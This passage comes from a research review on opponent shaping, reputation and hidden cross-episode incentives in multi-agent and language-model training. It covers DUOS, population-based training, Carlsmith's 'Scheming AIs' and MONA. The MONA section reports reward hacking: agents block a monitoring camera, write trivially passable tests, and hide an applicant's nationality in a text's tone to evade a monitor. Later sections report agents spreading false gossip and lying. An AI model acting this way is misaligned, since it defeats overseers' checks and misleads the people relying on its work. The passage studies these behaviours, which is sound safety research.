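¼ (A₁₀ + A₂₅ + A₅₀ + A₁₀₀)

where Aₕ is the average value of the agent's policies from the start of the lifetime through its first h updates. Lee and colleagues averaged over four horizons so that the agent would adapt quickly and also keep doing well later. The early policies count in all four averages. Each of the first 11 therefore gets about 16 times the weight of each of the last 50, and a slow investment has to be correspondingly more profitable. The researchers also trained opponents specifically to exploit the rule and added them to its training partners. In matching pennies, this cut what a new exploiter could gain from 0.38 to 0.14 per round.

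DUOS had the best average score in tournaments covering five games. With the best entrant in each game scored 1 and the worst 0, it averaged 0.82, ahead of Shaper at 0.71, M-FOS at 0.61 and a naive learner at 0.39. It came first in the prisoner's dilemma, second in matching pennies, third in both chicken and the Coin Game, and fifth of seven in the stag hunt. It played chicken and the stag hunt with the rule it had learned for the prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, its rule was almost identical to plain policy-gradient learning, so its third place there did not come from shaping.

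In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 3 and a lone defector gets 5, DUOS earned 3.96 per round against a naive learner, which earned 0.90. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner was cooperating 93 per cent of the time and DUOS only 16 per cent. To check that DUOS had caused this by changing its policy over time, Lee and colleagues replayed the lifetimes with DUOS using its final policy from the first match onward. The naive learner then cooperated only 14 per cent of the time in the last match.

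DUOS cooperated with copies of itself in 93 per cent of rounds, but this is weaker evidence of shaping than it might seem. In self-play training, Lee and colleagues credited both copies with the average of their two values, which made helping the other copy directly rewarding, much as a shared group reward would.

Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce COALA-PG, which has no public code. Their version learned to exploit naive learners at least as quickly as the original, but it did not learn to cooperate with other shapers in a mixed group. They entered only the version trained to exploit naive learners, and it came last in the prisoner's dilemma. The failure to cooperate casts some doubt on how easily mixed groups lead to cooperation, although a rebuilt method can fail for reasons unrelated to the underlying idea.

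### Shaping between language models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained small language models, all copies of Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, in trials of five 20-round episodes. The partner updated its weights after each episode, and the shaper updated its weights only after the fifth.

Language models of this kind have no running summary to carry between episodes, so the researchers put the memory into the prompt. Both the shaper and its partner saw the rules, the payoffs and the moves from the last round. The shaper also saw a count of how often each outcome had occurred in the trial so far.

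In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other and earned 1 each per round. When a shaper replaced one of them, it earned 3.96, close to the game's maximum of 4, and its partner earned 0.10. The results were nearly the same whether the partner initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. In chicken, the shaper always got its preferred outcome, in which it went straight and its partner swerved.

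In the stag hunt, by contrast, the shaper raised both players' payoffs from 1.30 to 3.96, because it could gain most by getting its partner to coordinate. The objective counts only the shaper's own reward in both cases, so whether a partner benefits from being shaped depends on the game.

The shaper's extra information does not explain its success in the prisoner's dilemma. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two ordinary learners a similar count of past outcomes, but cleared it after every episode, and both learners still ended up defecting. In chicken, the better-informed learner seemed to have an advantage, getting its preferred outcome in 80 per cent of runs. But the researchers also tried changing the letters its partner used for the two moves, which changed how often the partner swerved at the start. With those letters, the informed learner got the worse outcome every time.

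These results come from one small model choosing between two single-letter moves. The researchers also tested each shaper with the partner it had trained alongside, whereas Khan and colleagues tested theirs with new partners.

### Steering a partner's weights and building a reputation

An agent can shape its partner without building a reputation, although in both cases it accepts a lower payoff early on and benefits later, when its partner treats it better. A reputation is what others expect *this agent* to do, based on its past conduct. A shaped partner may have no such expectation and may simply have become more cooperative, as a dog trained by one owner might sit for anybody.

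The prisoner's dilemma results suggest that shaped partners often do not have an accurate view of the shaper:

| Shaper | Shaper's score | Naive partner's score | Both cooperate | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | −0.51 | −2.14 | −1 | −2 |
| Shaper | −0.1 | −2.8 | −1 | −2 |
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 | 3 | 1 |
| Language model | 3.96 | 0.10 | 3 | 1 |

In each case, the partner earned less than it could have secured by always defecting. A partner that correctly expected to be exploited would have stopped cooperating. In the DUOS tournament, the naive learner received DUOS's exact policy after every match, so it had nothing to infer from past behavior. It kept cooperating because it updated its own policy only one step at a time.

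Entrants in the chain-store game can also be wrong about an incumbent, so an inaccurate expectation does not rule out reputation. What would separate the two is whether the better treatment follows the agent or stays with the partner:

| Test | If the partner has new habits | If the partner has an expectation about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger takes the agent's place | The partner treats the stranger equally well at first | The partner treats it as an unknown |
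| The agent returns under a new name | Nothing changes | The agent loses its good treatment until it earns it again |
| The agent meets a new partner that has seen its record | The record makes no difference | The new partner acts on the record |

The experiments above do not include these tests. They mostly pair two players at a time, and the naive partners have no name or other label by which to recognise a shaper. Khan and colleagues did use new partners, and the shaper's skill carried over to them, but no reputation did because those partners knew nothing of the shaper's past. The shaper had to start steering from scratch each time.

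A drop in the agent's payoff after a change of partner would not show that it had built a reputation either. The price-setting programs also earned much less when paired with new rivals, although they had no names and saw only recent prices. Two policies that have adapted to each other can do badly with other partners even if neither contains any expectation about a particular agent. Lee and colleagues' test with a fixed policy is also inconclusive. It shows that the naive learner's cooperation depended on how DUOS had behaved earlier, but this would also be true if the cooperation rested on a reputation.

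With only one partner, the distinction between habit and expectation hardly affects the investment condition. The agent benefits from better treatment either way, so d and m are the same. In a larger population the distinction matters, because a partner that has become generally cooperative will also cooperate with other agents, including ones that did nothing to bring this about. The shaper then bears the whole loss from shaping the partner but gets only a share of the benefit, like one of 50 incumbents that entrants cannot tell apart.

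### Cooperation without trials

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary episodes can produce similar behaviour if the partner adapts before the episode ends. Its agents are sequence models, networks that choose each move using the whole history of the episode so far. Such a network can adjust to its partner while its weights stay fixed, which is known as in-context learning.

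The agents played the prisoner's dilemma in episodes of 100 rounds. Each agent faced another learning agent in half of its episodes and a randomly drawn fixed strategy in the other half. Like an M-FOS policy, each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had.

The random strategies made it worthwhile for an agent to find out how its partner was playing. In a long game, constant cooperation scores higher than constant defection against only about 7 per cent of them. An agent that cooperates with everyone therefore does badly, but one that defects against everyone misses the few that reward cooperation. The agents learned to identify how their partner was playing and adjust within the episode.

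This lets an ordinary return capture the value of early moves. If a partner adjusts at round 20 to what an agent did in rounds 1 to 19, the agent can collect the benefit in the remaining 80 rounds. Both w and d are then positive, even though no objective spans several episodes. Each agent adapts quickly within an episode, as the naive learner does in a trial. Its weights change slowly, and through these changes it learns to take advantage of adaptable partners, as a shaper does.

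Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in stages:

- They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify a partner's strategy and approach the best response within an episode.
- They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating.
- They paired two agents that had both learned to extort. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within episodes and then through changes to their weights.

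In the full mixture, agents trained with either a standard policy-gradient method or one that used a model of the game to look 15 rounds ahead came to cooperate with each other. The standard method was less stable in the last of the three stages, where some pairs began to cooperate but later went back to defecting.

These results support Meulemans and colleagues' account of how extortion turns into cooperation, even though Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the mixed-group result. However, the two papers share several authors, and the newer one tests only the two-player prisoner's dilemma.

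### Why identity information can hurt

Weis and colleagues then removed the fixed strategies, so that learning agents played only each other, and the agents ended up in mutual defection. Their partners were all much alike, so they had little reason to learn to read a partner's behaviour. An agent has no reason to treat a partner well if that partner doesn't respond to how it is treated.

The agents also fell into mutual defection when they were told whom they were facing, even though the fixed strategies were still in the mixture. This is surprising if one expects identity to help cooperation, as it did in the Clean Up experiments.

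Before an episode with a fixed strategy, the agent received all five of that strategy's probabilities rather than just a name, while before an episode with another learner it received a row of zeros. The agent could therefore play the best response to a fixed strategy from the first move, without having to test its partner.

Weis and colleagues conclude that agents need a reason to infer how a partner plays. The row of zeros probably also did harm by splitting training into two problems. An agent could learn one way to play against fixed strategies and another to use whenever it saw the zeros. It would use the second only against other learners, so its training against them would be much the same as if there were no fixed strategies. Without the label, an agent has to watch an unfamiliar learner and adapt to it, as it would with any unknown partner, and this adaptation makes the agent worth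 rewarding.

The identity information in Clean Up drew attention to conduct by showing what each player had recently contributed, whereas here it made conduct irrelevant. The zeros were also the same for every learner and carried no record from one episode to the next, so they could not support a reputation for any particular agent. An experiment testing whether names help or hurt would need to give each learner a unique, lasting label that reveals nothing about its strategy, and let partners remember what they had seen it do.

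## Hidden incentives revealed by population-based training

Researchers set up trials to make an agent take account of its partner's learning. Designers also add outer loops for other reasons, often just to find good training settings, and such a loop can unintentionally reward investments across episodes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduces simple tests that detect this.

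Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) is a change in a learner's future inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a program that predicts which news articles people will click can become more accurate by predicting better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. ADS is not always bad. An effective collision warning also changes its future data, by making collisions rarer. Building a reputation is a case of ADS because an incumbent that fights entrants changes how later ones behave.

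Krueger and colleagues separate three things that people often run together when they say that a learner "has an incentive":

- An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance.
- It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden.
- The learner pursues it if it actually behaves that way.

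When some readers are easier to predict than others, the news program has an incentive to drive the less predictable ones away. The incentive stays hidden if the algorithm adjusts the program only for its error on the current click. A learner may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it has too little data or an easier way to improve, so the absence of auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) doesn't prove that the incentive is hidden. The tests are therefore simple enough that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive the training revealed.

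### How population-based training works

The outer loop in most of these tests is population-based training (PBT), which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced as a way to tune hyperparameters. These are settings, such as the size of each weight change, that govern learning but that the learning algorithm does not itself adjust. The version that Krueger and colleagues use works like this:

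1. The program starts a population of learners with different weights and settings.
2. Each learner trains with its ordinary algorithm for T steps. T is called the interval.
3. The program scores every learner on a chosen measure of performance.
4. It replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of learners from the best 20 per cent, including both their weights and their settings.
5. It changes the settings at random, leaves the weights alone and returns to step 2.

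The measure in step 3 can differ from the quantity that the ordinary algorithm increases. Jaderberg and colleagues count this as an advantage, since designers often care about something that gradient methods can't optimise directly. But it also allows the two levels of training to reward different behaviour.

Step 4 gives PBT more control over behaviour than most tuning methods have. PBT copies the weights, so it can spread a cooperative policy directly, many times in a single training run. A method that only chose learning rates could at best favour cooperative learners indirectly.

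### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the reinforcement-learning test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which its opponent is its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 1/2 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −1/2.

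The learner has one adjustable number, which sets its probability of defecting, and observes nothing, not even its last action. It trains with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, at a discount of 0. In the investment condition, c is 1/2 and the later benefit is 1, but w is 0, so the learner should defect. Krueger and colleagues want the incentive to influence the future to stay hidden, so a learner passes their test if it defects and fails if it mostly cooperates.

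The learners almost always defected without an outer loop but often cooperated with population-based training (PBT), even though the rewards and the discount were the same. PBT scored each learner on its reward at the last step of the interval.

A little algebra shows how the two levels of training come apart. Suppose a learner's probability of cooperating has stayed at p for a while. It then cooperated at the previous step with probability p, which is worth 1, and cooperates now with probability p, which costs 1/2. Its expected reward is

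p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2

This rises with p, so more cooperative learners score higher on average when the program ranks them. Between rankings, REINFORCE pushes every learner towards defection because it treats the previous action as fixed and accounts only for the −p/2 term.

Cooperation was more common when the interval was short, because a short interval means more rankings and less time for REINFORCE to undo their effect. A longer interval gives the outer loop a longer horizon, but this doesn't help because the benefit of cooperating arrives after a single step. Larger populations also cooperated more. Krueger and colleagues tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, and suggest that a large population is more likely to contain a few exceptionally cooperative learners, which PBT then copies.

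For slower investments, a short interval would probably have the opposite effect. If the program ranks the population while a learner's investment is still lowering its score, it may replace that learner before the benefit arrives. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) makes the general point that PBT's greedy selection can lead to worse performance later in training.

### Selection over time and correlation with the past

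PBT produced cooperation even when T was 1 and the program ranked learners after every step. The cooperation therefore can't be due only to the fact that PBT evaluates learners over several steps while REINFORCE uses one.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate the other cause with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns 1/2, so the program copies it over another learner. At the next step, the copy earns 1/2 because it has taken over an environment where the last action was cooperation. The original defector earns −1/2, the worst score, so the program replaces it with a copy of the other defector, which changes nothing. If the example continues, both defectors earn −1/2 at the next step, and the program begins to replace them with cooperators. A few steps later, all five cooperate again.

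Each ranking in this example covers only one step. Cooperators do well because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to be in a good state. A one-step score reflects this correlation between a learner's policy and its situation.

To separate the two causes, the researchers looked for algorithms with only one of them. They first replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to increase total reward over the last T steps. This loop evaluates learners over time but does not use the correlation, and it produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1.

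To test the effect of correlation alone, they used Q-learning with a discount of 0 and no outer loop. The learner averaged the rewards from each action, usually took the action with the higher average, and chose at random on 10 per cent of steps. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

If the learner's previous action were equally likely to be either one, regardless of its current action, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the learner would defect. But the learner tends to repeat its previous action. While it is mostly cooperating, it usually cooperates after having cooperated, which earns 0. Its occasional random defections earn 1/2, which slowly raises the average for defecting until the learner switches. It then defects after having defected, which earns −1/2, so the average for defecting falls and the learner goes back to cooperating.

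The reported values fit this account. In the cooperative runs, both averages stayed near −0.07, which requires about 93 per cent of cooperations and 43 per cent of defections to follow a cooperation. Those two percentages are compatible only if the learner cooperates about 86 per cent of the time.

The effect is fragile, though. The learner always learned to defect unless the researchers started it in the cooperative state, with an artificial memory of having defected and earned −1/2. Even then, only 10 of 30 runs ended in cooperation. The learners that cooperated still did so in runs of 50,000 steps.

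*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) helps explain why the cooperative runs never settle. It studies problems in which rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one available, given that the agent follows that policy. The paper proves that a learner that uses action values can converge only to a ratifiable policy, if its values become accurate and it eventually stops taking inferior actions.

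In the game against one's past self, defecting is better by 1/2 for any fixed probability of cooperating, so only constant defection is ratifiable. The theorem does not strictly cover Krueger and colleagues' Q-learner, which never stops exploring, but the same reasoning applies. If the learner settled on cooperating 95 per cent of the time, defecting would give an average reward of 0.45 and cooperating −0.05, so it would switch to defecting. Bell and colleagues note that how often an agent takes each action can converge even when its policy does not, which seems to be what happened here.

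Population-based training scores whole policies, so it can favour one that is not ratifiable. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the result by Bell and colleagues as a reason to build agents that evaluate policies more directly. A designer who wants myopic behaviour has the opposite concern, because an outer loop that compares policies may bring back the incentive that a zero discount was meant to hide.

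### Predictions and news

Krueger and colleagues also ran a test without any actions or rewards in the usual sense. A program predicts two random numbers that each average 0, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting 0 for both minimizes the loss at the current step. If its prediction for one number exceeds 0.5, however, the other number has no variance at the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the other number's variance from the next loss, so it lowers the total expected loss over the two steps if that variance is more than 0.25.

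The results matched those of the prisoner's dilemma. Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent kept their predictions low, while those trained with PBT in large populations often made the deliberately bad prediction, so the effect doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

A larger simulation models news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the program chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. Users become more interested in the topic of the top article. They also become more or less likely to come back, depending on how much that topic interests them. The program is trained only to predict the click.

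The researchers ran this 20 times with PBT and 20 times without, using 20 learners each time and an interval of 10 steps. With PBT, accuracy rose faster, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, nearly all users were typically of one type.

Krueger and colleagues compared programs at the same accuracy, because more accurate programs might change their users more anyway. Above 60 per cent accuracy, programs trained with PBT caused larger shifts than ordinary programs. At low accuracy they caused smaller shifts, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the incentive PBT had revealed. The simulation produces some drift under any algorithm, so the evidence is the difference between PBT and ordinary training. That difference was consistent only when the initial mix of users was roughly even and the mix changed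 faster than users' interests did.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. The program runs N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. Cooperating still raises the next reward by 1 in the copy the learner leaves, but another learner receives that reward. If N is larger than the number of steps between rankings, no learner returns to a copy before the next ranking.

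This leaves the later benefit in place but cuts m to 0, much like anonymous rematching, in which the return for a favour usually goes to a stranger. The cooperator is even worse off under PBT because the learners compete for rank. It gives up 1/2 and also raises a rival's score by 1.

Context swapping brought cooperation and deliberately bad predictions down to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. It also left no Q-learner cooperating most of the time, because the state a learner met no longer reflected its own last action. The main exception was a population of ten that PBT ranked after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. One possible reason is that frequent copying soon fills a small population with near-identical learners, so a cooperator's successor is often its own copy. Chance also has more influence in a small population.

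In the news simulation, context swapping made little difference to the shifts that PBT caused, and it slowed learning when there was no PBT. The copies of the environment diverge as their users change, so a program that suits one copy may work badly in the next. Krueger and colleagues think this makes the method inappropriate there. Any set of real markets or communities would probably diverge too.

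A true reputation might also survive context swapping. In the unit test, the benefit of cooperating stays in the environment where the learner cooperated and goes to the next learner placed there, whereas a reputation follows its owner. If learners kept recognisable names as they moved, and partners in every copy could look up the same records, a learner that behaved well in one copy would get better treatment in the next. Context swapping would then leave m high, and the designer would also have to change the names or separate the records to hide the incentive.

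### What changes with real partners

The game against one's past self has no second agent, and nothing in it forms a belief. The environment stores the last action and uses it to set the next reward by a fixed rule, so d is 1 by construction. The test shows how a training process that appears to ignore the future can still reinforce giving up immediate reward for later reward, but it gives no evidence about whether partners would form expectations about the learner.

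An example from Bell and colleagues is closer to reputation. Suppose a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and the careful days probably go better. Once many such cars always drive carefully, people learn that they rarely take risks and may cut in front of them more often. The daily experiment would miss this drawback because other drivers' expectations stay fixed while it compares the two styles.

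PBT does not reliably produce cooperation when agents have real partners. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used PBT to train 50 agents in a version of Clean Up, in random groups of five. PBT ranked agents on a long moving average of their own total reward per episode, which gave selection a long enough horizon. The groups' total reward still fell to about 0, because cleaning gives an agent no advantage over the rivals in its group.

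Wang and colleagues then gave each agent a small extra network that turned information about everyone's recent rewards into an additional reward, and let PBT adjust that network too. With random groups, this did no better in Clean Up. Two changes worked:

- The program grouped agents with others that had recently cleaned about as much. Cleaners then mostly helped other cleaners. This worked only in combination with the extra reward networks.
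- All five agents in an episode shared one reward network, and PBT selected these networks by the *group's* total reward. Groups then did well even when the program formed them at random.

Neither change relies on reputation, since agents had no lasting names by which others could recognise them in later episodes. The results suggest that when agents play with strangers, lengthening the period over which an outer loop ranks individuals is not enough to make it reward cooperation. Designers also have to ensure that the benefits reach the policies that gave up reward to produce them.

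### The episode a designer has in mind and the span that training rewards

If an outer loop can reward results beyond the end of an episode, the word "episode" is a poor guide to what a learner has an incentive to do. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two meanings of the word. The "intuitive episode" is whatever natural-seeming unit the designer calls an episode, such as one game of chess or one conversation. The "incentivized episode" is the span of time within which training directly pressures the model to care about consequences.

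The incentivized episode has an upper limit. If training runs from January to July, it can't be longer than six months, because no weight update can respond to anything that happens after training ends. Below that limit, its length depends on the training algorithm. In Carlsmith's example, each day an agent can take 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent, and the designer calls each day an episode. If training pushes the agent to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

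Carlsmith understands that plain policy-gradient learners take the 1, citing the tests by Krueger and colleagues, but is unsure whether starting the day with an unexpected 10 might reinforce whatever the agent happens to do that day, since its reward is higher than usual. On average it doesn't, because the agent gets the extra 10 whatever it does that day, so the 10 cancels out of a policy-gradient update, like the incumbent's extra 3 in the earlier example. For the Q-learner, the 10 isn't guaranteed to cancel out, because its averages mix rewards from periods when it was behaving differently.

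Designers can misjudge the span even without an outer loop. Carlsmith notes that standard language-model training rewards computation that helps predict later words as well as the next one. Someone who treated each word as an episode would wrongly conclude that training never rewards looking ahead. Some recent methods lengthen the span on purpose. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), the environment resets after each episode, but the language-model agent keeps the transcripts of all earlier episodes.

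Carlsmith expects that outer loops will often exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, which fits the experiments. REINFORCE adjusts every learner throughout the interval, whereas PBT replaces a fifth of them at the end. Cooperation also faded when rankings were rare or the population was small. Carlsmith thinks even weaker outer loops, such as researchers trying several algorithms and keeping the best, matter little by comparison. That seems reasonable for a slow or subtle investment, but it is less reassuring if researchers compare many versions of an agent and good conduct towards customers or partners strongly affects the results.

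A short span also does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. A model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes might learn the goal of collecting them at any time, if the two goals lead to the same behaviour in training. Carlsmith argues that training penalises the broader goal only when the model gives up reward within the episode to pursue it. Building a reputation normally involves that sacrifice, so training with a short span should discourage it, but only where the opportunity comes up during training.

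### Short-horizon training as a safeguard

Some researchers use short-horizon training to keep certain long-term incentives hidden. *MONA*, or Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), is the most developed proposal. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps that together earn a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Like building a reputation, such a plan needs an early step that makes sense only because of what it brings later.

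Where ordinary reinforcement learning adds expected later rewards to the immediate one, MONA trains each action to maximise

immediate reward + overseer's approval

Under MONA, the approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later, which the overseer must give without observing what the action leads to. The agent can then learn to follow long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode deliberately excludes predictions like the overseer's, so the incentivized episode under MONA is one step long even if the agent's behaviour appears far-sighted.

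Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then the code itself, and its reward depended partly on passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. In another setting, a model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. Ordinary training taught the model to convey the nationality through the text's tone without triggering the monitor that checked for it, but MONA training did not.

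The remaining setting was a small grid where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera monitored it. Agents with a long optimisation horizon learned to block the camera and push in two boxes, while fully myopic agents didn't. When the approval was less accurate, agents needed a longer horizon to do the job well, but lengthening it made the hack more likely.

These results depend on approval that is not based on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also had a frozen copy of the decision-maker finish each case and used its score as the approval. The model went back to hiding nationality in the summary because, although the objective was still only one step long, the reward again depended on real consequences.

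The PBT experiments suggest that an outer loop could make agents' weights depend on long-term outcomes, even if no single agent's training objective extends beyond one step. For example, a developer might train several agents with MONA and repeatedly copy the ones with the best real-world results. None of the MONA experiments tests this combination.

MONA also limits performance, because an agent can't learn a good strategy whose early steps make no sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. MONA also doesn't address undesirable behaviour that is rewarded within a single step, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. The researchers advised against using it on the systems of the time, which they thought developers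 could monitor and correct by simpler means.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested MONA with approval from a trained model. In the neural-network version of the original grid experiments, ordinary training led to the hack in 91.5 per cent of cases, while MONA with perfect approval never did and led to the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent. In Heath's best run with learned approval, there was still no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. In most of the failures, the agent did not complete the task at all. Heath's agents trained for a few thousand steps at most, compared with about a million in the original, so the short training may explain much of the shortfall.

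Approval can also restore an incentive to build a reputation. Suppose a refund costs a shop's agent 1 and the agent's objective ends with the current customer. Ordinary short-horizon training would teach the agent to refuse the refund. If the overseer expects the refund to bring in more business and adds an approval of 2, the agent learns to give it. The approval offsets the cost c, much as the built-in penalty did in Clean Up, so the agent doesn't have to learn how customers respond. It would therefore learn to build only the reputations that its overseer thinks worthwhile, and would keep building them even if the overseer were wrong about the customers.

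## Language-model agents that remember past encounters

A language model can treat a partner differently because of something the partner did last week, even though the model's weights have not changed since. A program only has to save a note about the encounter and add it to the prompt, the text the model reads before it responds. The note can give the partner's name, what it did and to whom. Developers usually call the model an agent once they combine it with instructions, tools and saved notes.

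When a game restarts, the effect on a language-model agent that keeps notes about other players depends on whether the program deletes those notes. If the notes stay, the agent can begin the new game already distrusting a player that cheated in an earlier one. If the program deletes them, the agent loses that distrust, because its weights hold nothing about that player.

### Behaviour that a prompt brings out and behaviour that training rewards

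In the investment condition, w is the weight that a training objective gives to later encounters. The experiments below have no such objective because they do not train the models. Instead, the researchers write a goal into the prompt, such as maximising total points. If the model gives up points now so that others will treat it better later, it did not learn to do so from this game but is drawing on its earlier training, which included a great deal of human writing about trust, revenge and repeated games. The weight on later encounters therefore depends on how the model responds to the prompt, and rewording the prompt can change it.

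The sequence models that Weis and colleagues trained also adapted to their partners while their weights stayed fixed, but they had learned to do so through reinforcement learning in the same game. When a model without such training cooperates with partners that have good records, this is evidence of how it would behave in a similar deployment, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave after training with the game's points as reward, which could strengthen the behaviour or remove it.

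In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which only the prompt could have led a model to act to protect its reputation. They tested five small models, two instruction-tuned models and three reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In each trial, a model played one round of the prisoner's dilemma with a stranger that had a short history and a public score between −5 and 5. The prompt stated that future opponents would see the model's choice in half the trials, and that the choice was anonymous in the other half.

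The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. The models were much less inclined to protect their own records. Telling them that their choice was public raised cooperation by 12 points for reasoning models and 4 points for instruction-tuned models. Each trial ended after one round, so no future opponent saw the choice, and this increase was purely a response to the wording.

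Wording also changed how models played longer games. Over 30 rounds against scripted partners, the reasoning models often worked out the best move for the current round alone and defected. Jung and colleagues then kept the payoffs and rules the same but added a reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total. The reasoning model Qwen3-8B had cooperated 53 points more often with generous partners than with exploitative ones, and the reminder raised this gap to 80. The instruction-tuned model they tried showed no such improvement.

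In another experiment, Jung and colleagues removed names. Five copies of a model played one another in ten-round matches, and each copy saw only the moves of the current match and a total count of everyone's past cooperation and defection. Cooperating therefore improved a record that all five shared, as it does for incumbents that entrants cannot tell apart. When the prompt told two of the five to always cooperate, the other three cooperated more if they were reasoning models, but not if they were instruction-tuned. The three may have been responding to their partner's moves in the current match or to the improved group average, neither of which would be a particular agent's reputation.

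### Gossip between strangers

In *SODE*, the program supplied the public scores. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could produce a usable record themselves by talking. The agents played the donation game. No pair met twice, and only the two players involved saw what the donor did. The recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. Every agent was prompted to pursue its own long-term gain.

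Without gossip, six of the eight models tested never donated, including all four reasoning models. With gossip, average donation rates ranged from 60 to 100 per cent. One of DeepSeek's reasoning models went from never donating to always donating. Two other reasoning models averaged about 70 per cent, but their results varied widely over the five runs.

These results are for a game that the prompt described as continuing indefinitely. When the prompt said which round was the last, the reasoning models mostly refused to donate even with gossip, as Selten's argument predicts, while some ordinary chat models kept donating. The trained price-setters in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* kept their prices high to the last period, perhaps because they had learned by trial and error, whereas a reasoning model can work through Selten's argument in words or recall it from its training data.

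The "indefinite" games were short in practice. In a run where every agent always donated, each agent's donations minus its refusals equaled 4, so each was a donor only four times. The models were responding to a future described to them, much as they did in *SODE*.

Language models can already interpret praise, so agents that gossip in ordinary language avoid the confusion over scores that hampered the Q-learners in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*. Cooperation dropped sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with 1s and 0s without saying which was good.

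The recipient gains little from an honest report because it will never meet the donor again. When the Q-learners had to judge one another without reward, their scores became meaningless. The language models mostly praised donors, and the reasoning models mostly criticised those who refused, presumably because of habits from earlier training. Agents trained only to earn points might lose those habits.

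Zhu and colleagues also added two agents that praised each other, spread false criticism of everyone else and never donated. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than these two, because they compared the messages with their own experience.

A record of agents' past behaviour protects only the kind of behaviour it describes. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues had twenty copies of GPT-5 mini build up industry and military forces while drawing on a shared natural resource. Agents could attack their neighbours to seize industrial capacity and could announce whom they would attack next. When they could also see how truthful their neighbours' past announcements had been, the share of runs in which the resource ran out fell from 13 per cent to 0, but the number of attacks barely changed. An agent that carried out the attacks it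 announced had a perfect record for truthfulness, so the record gave it no reason to attack less.

### Fixed partners and visible records in CoopEval

The donation game let reputation work alone. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared it with other ways of supporting cooperation, using six model set-ups: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four games:

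- the prisoner's dilemma
- a public goods game, in which three players decide whether to pay into a pot that grows by half and is then shared equally
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other's price
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

In the repeated versions, the prompt gave an 80 per cent chance of another round and showed what had happened in the last three rounds. Models either kept the same partners or changed partners every round and saw the new partners' records. A deeper version of the record also covered the partners' earlier partners, and *their* earlier partners. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates, the average payoffs were:

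| | One round, no history | Fixed partners | Changing partners, visible records | Changing partners, deeper records |
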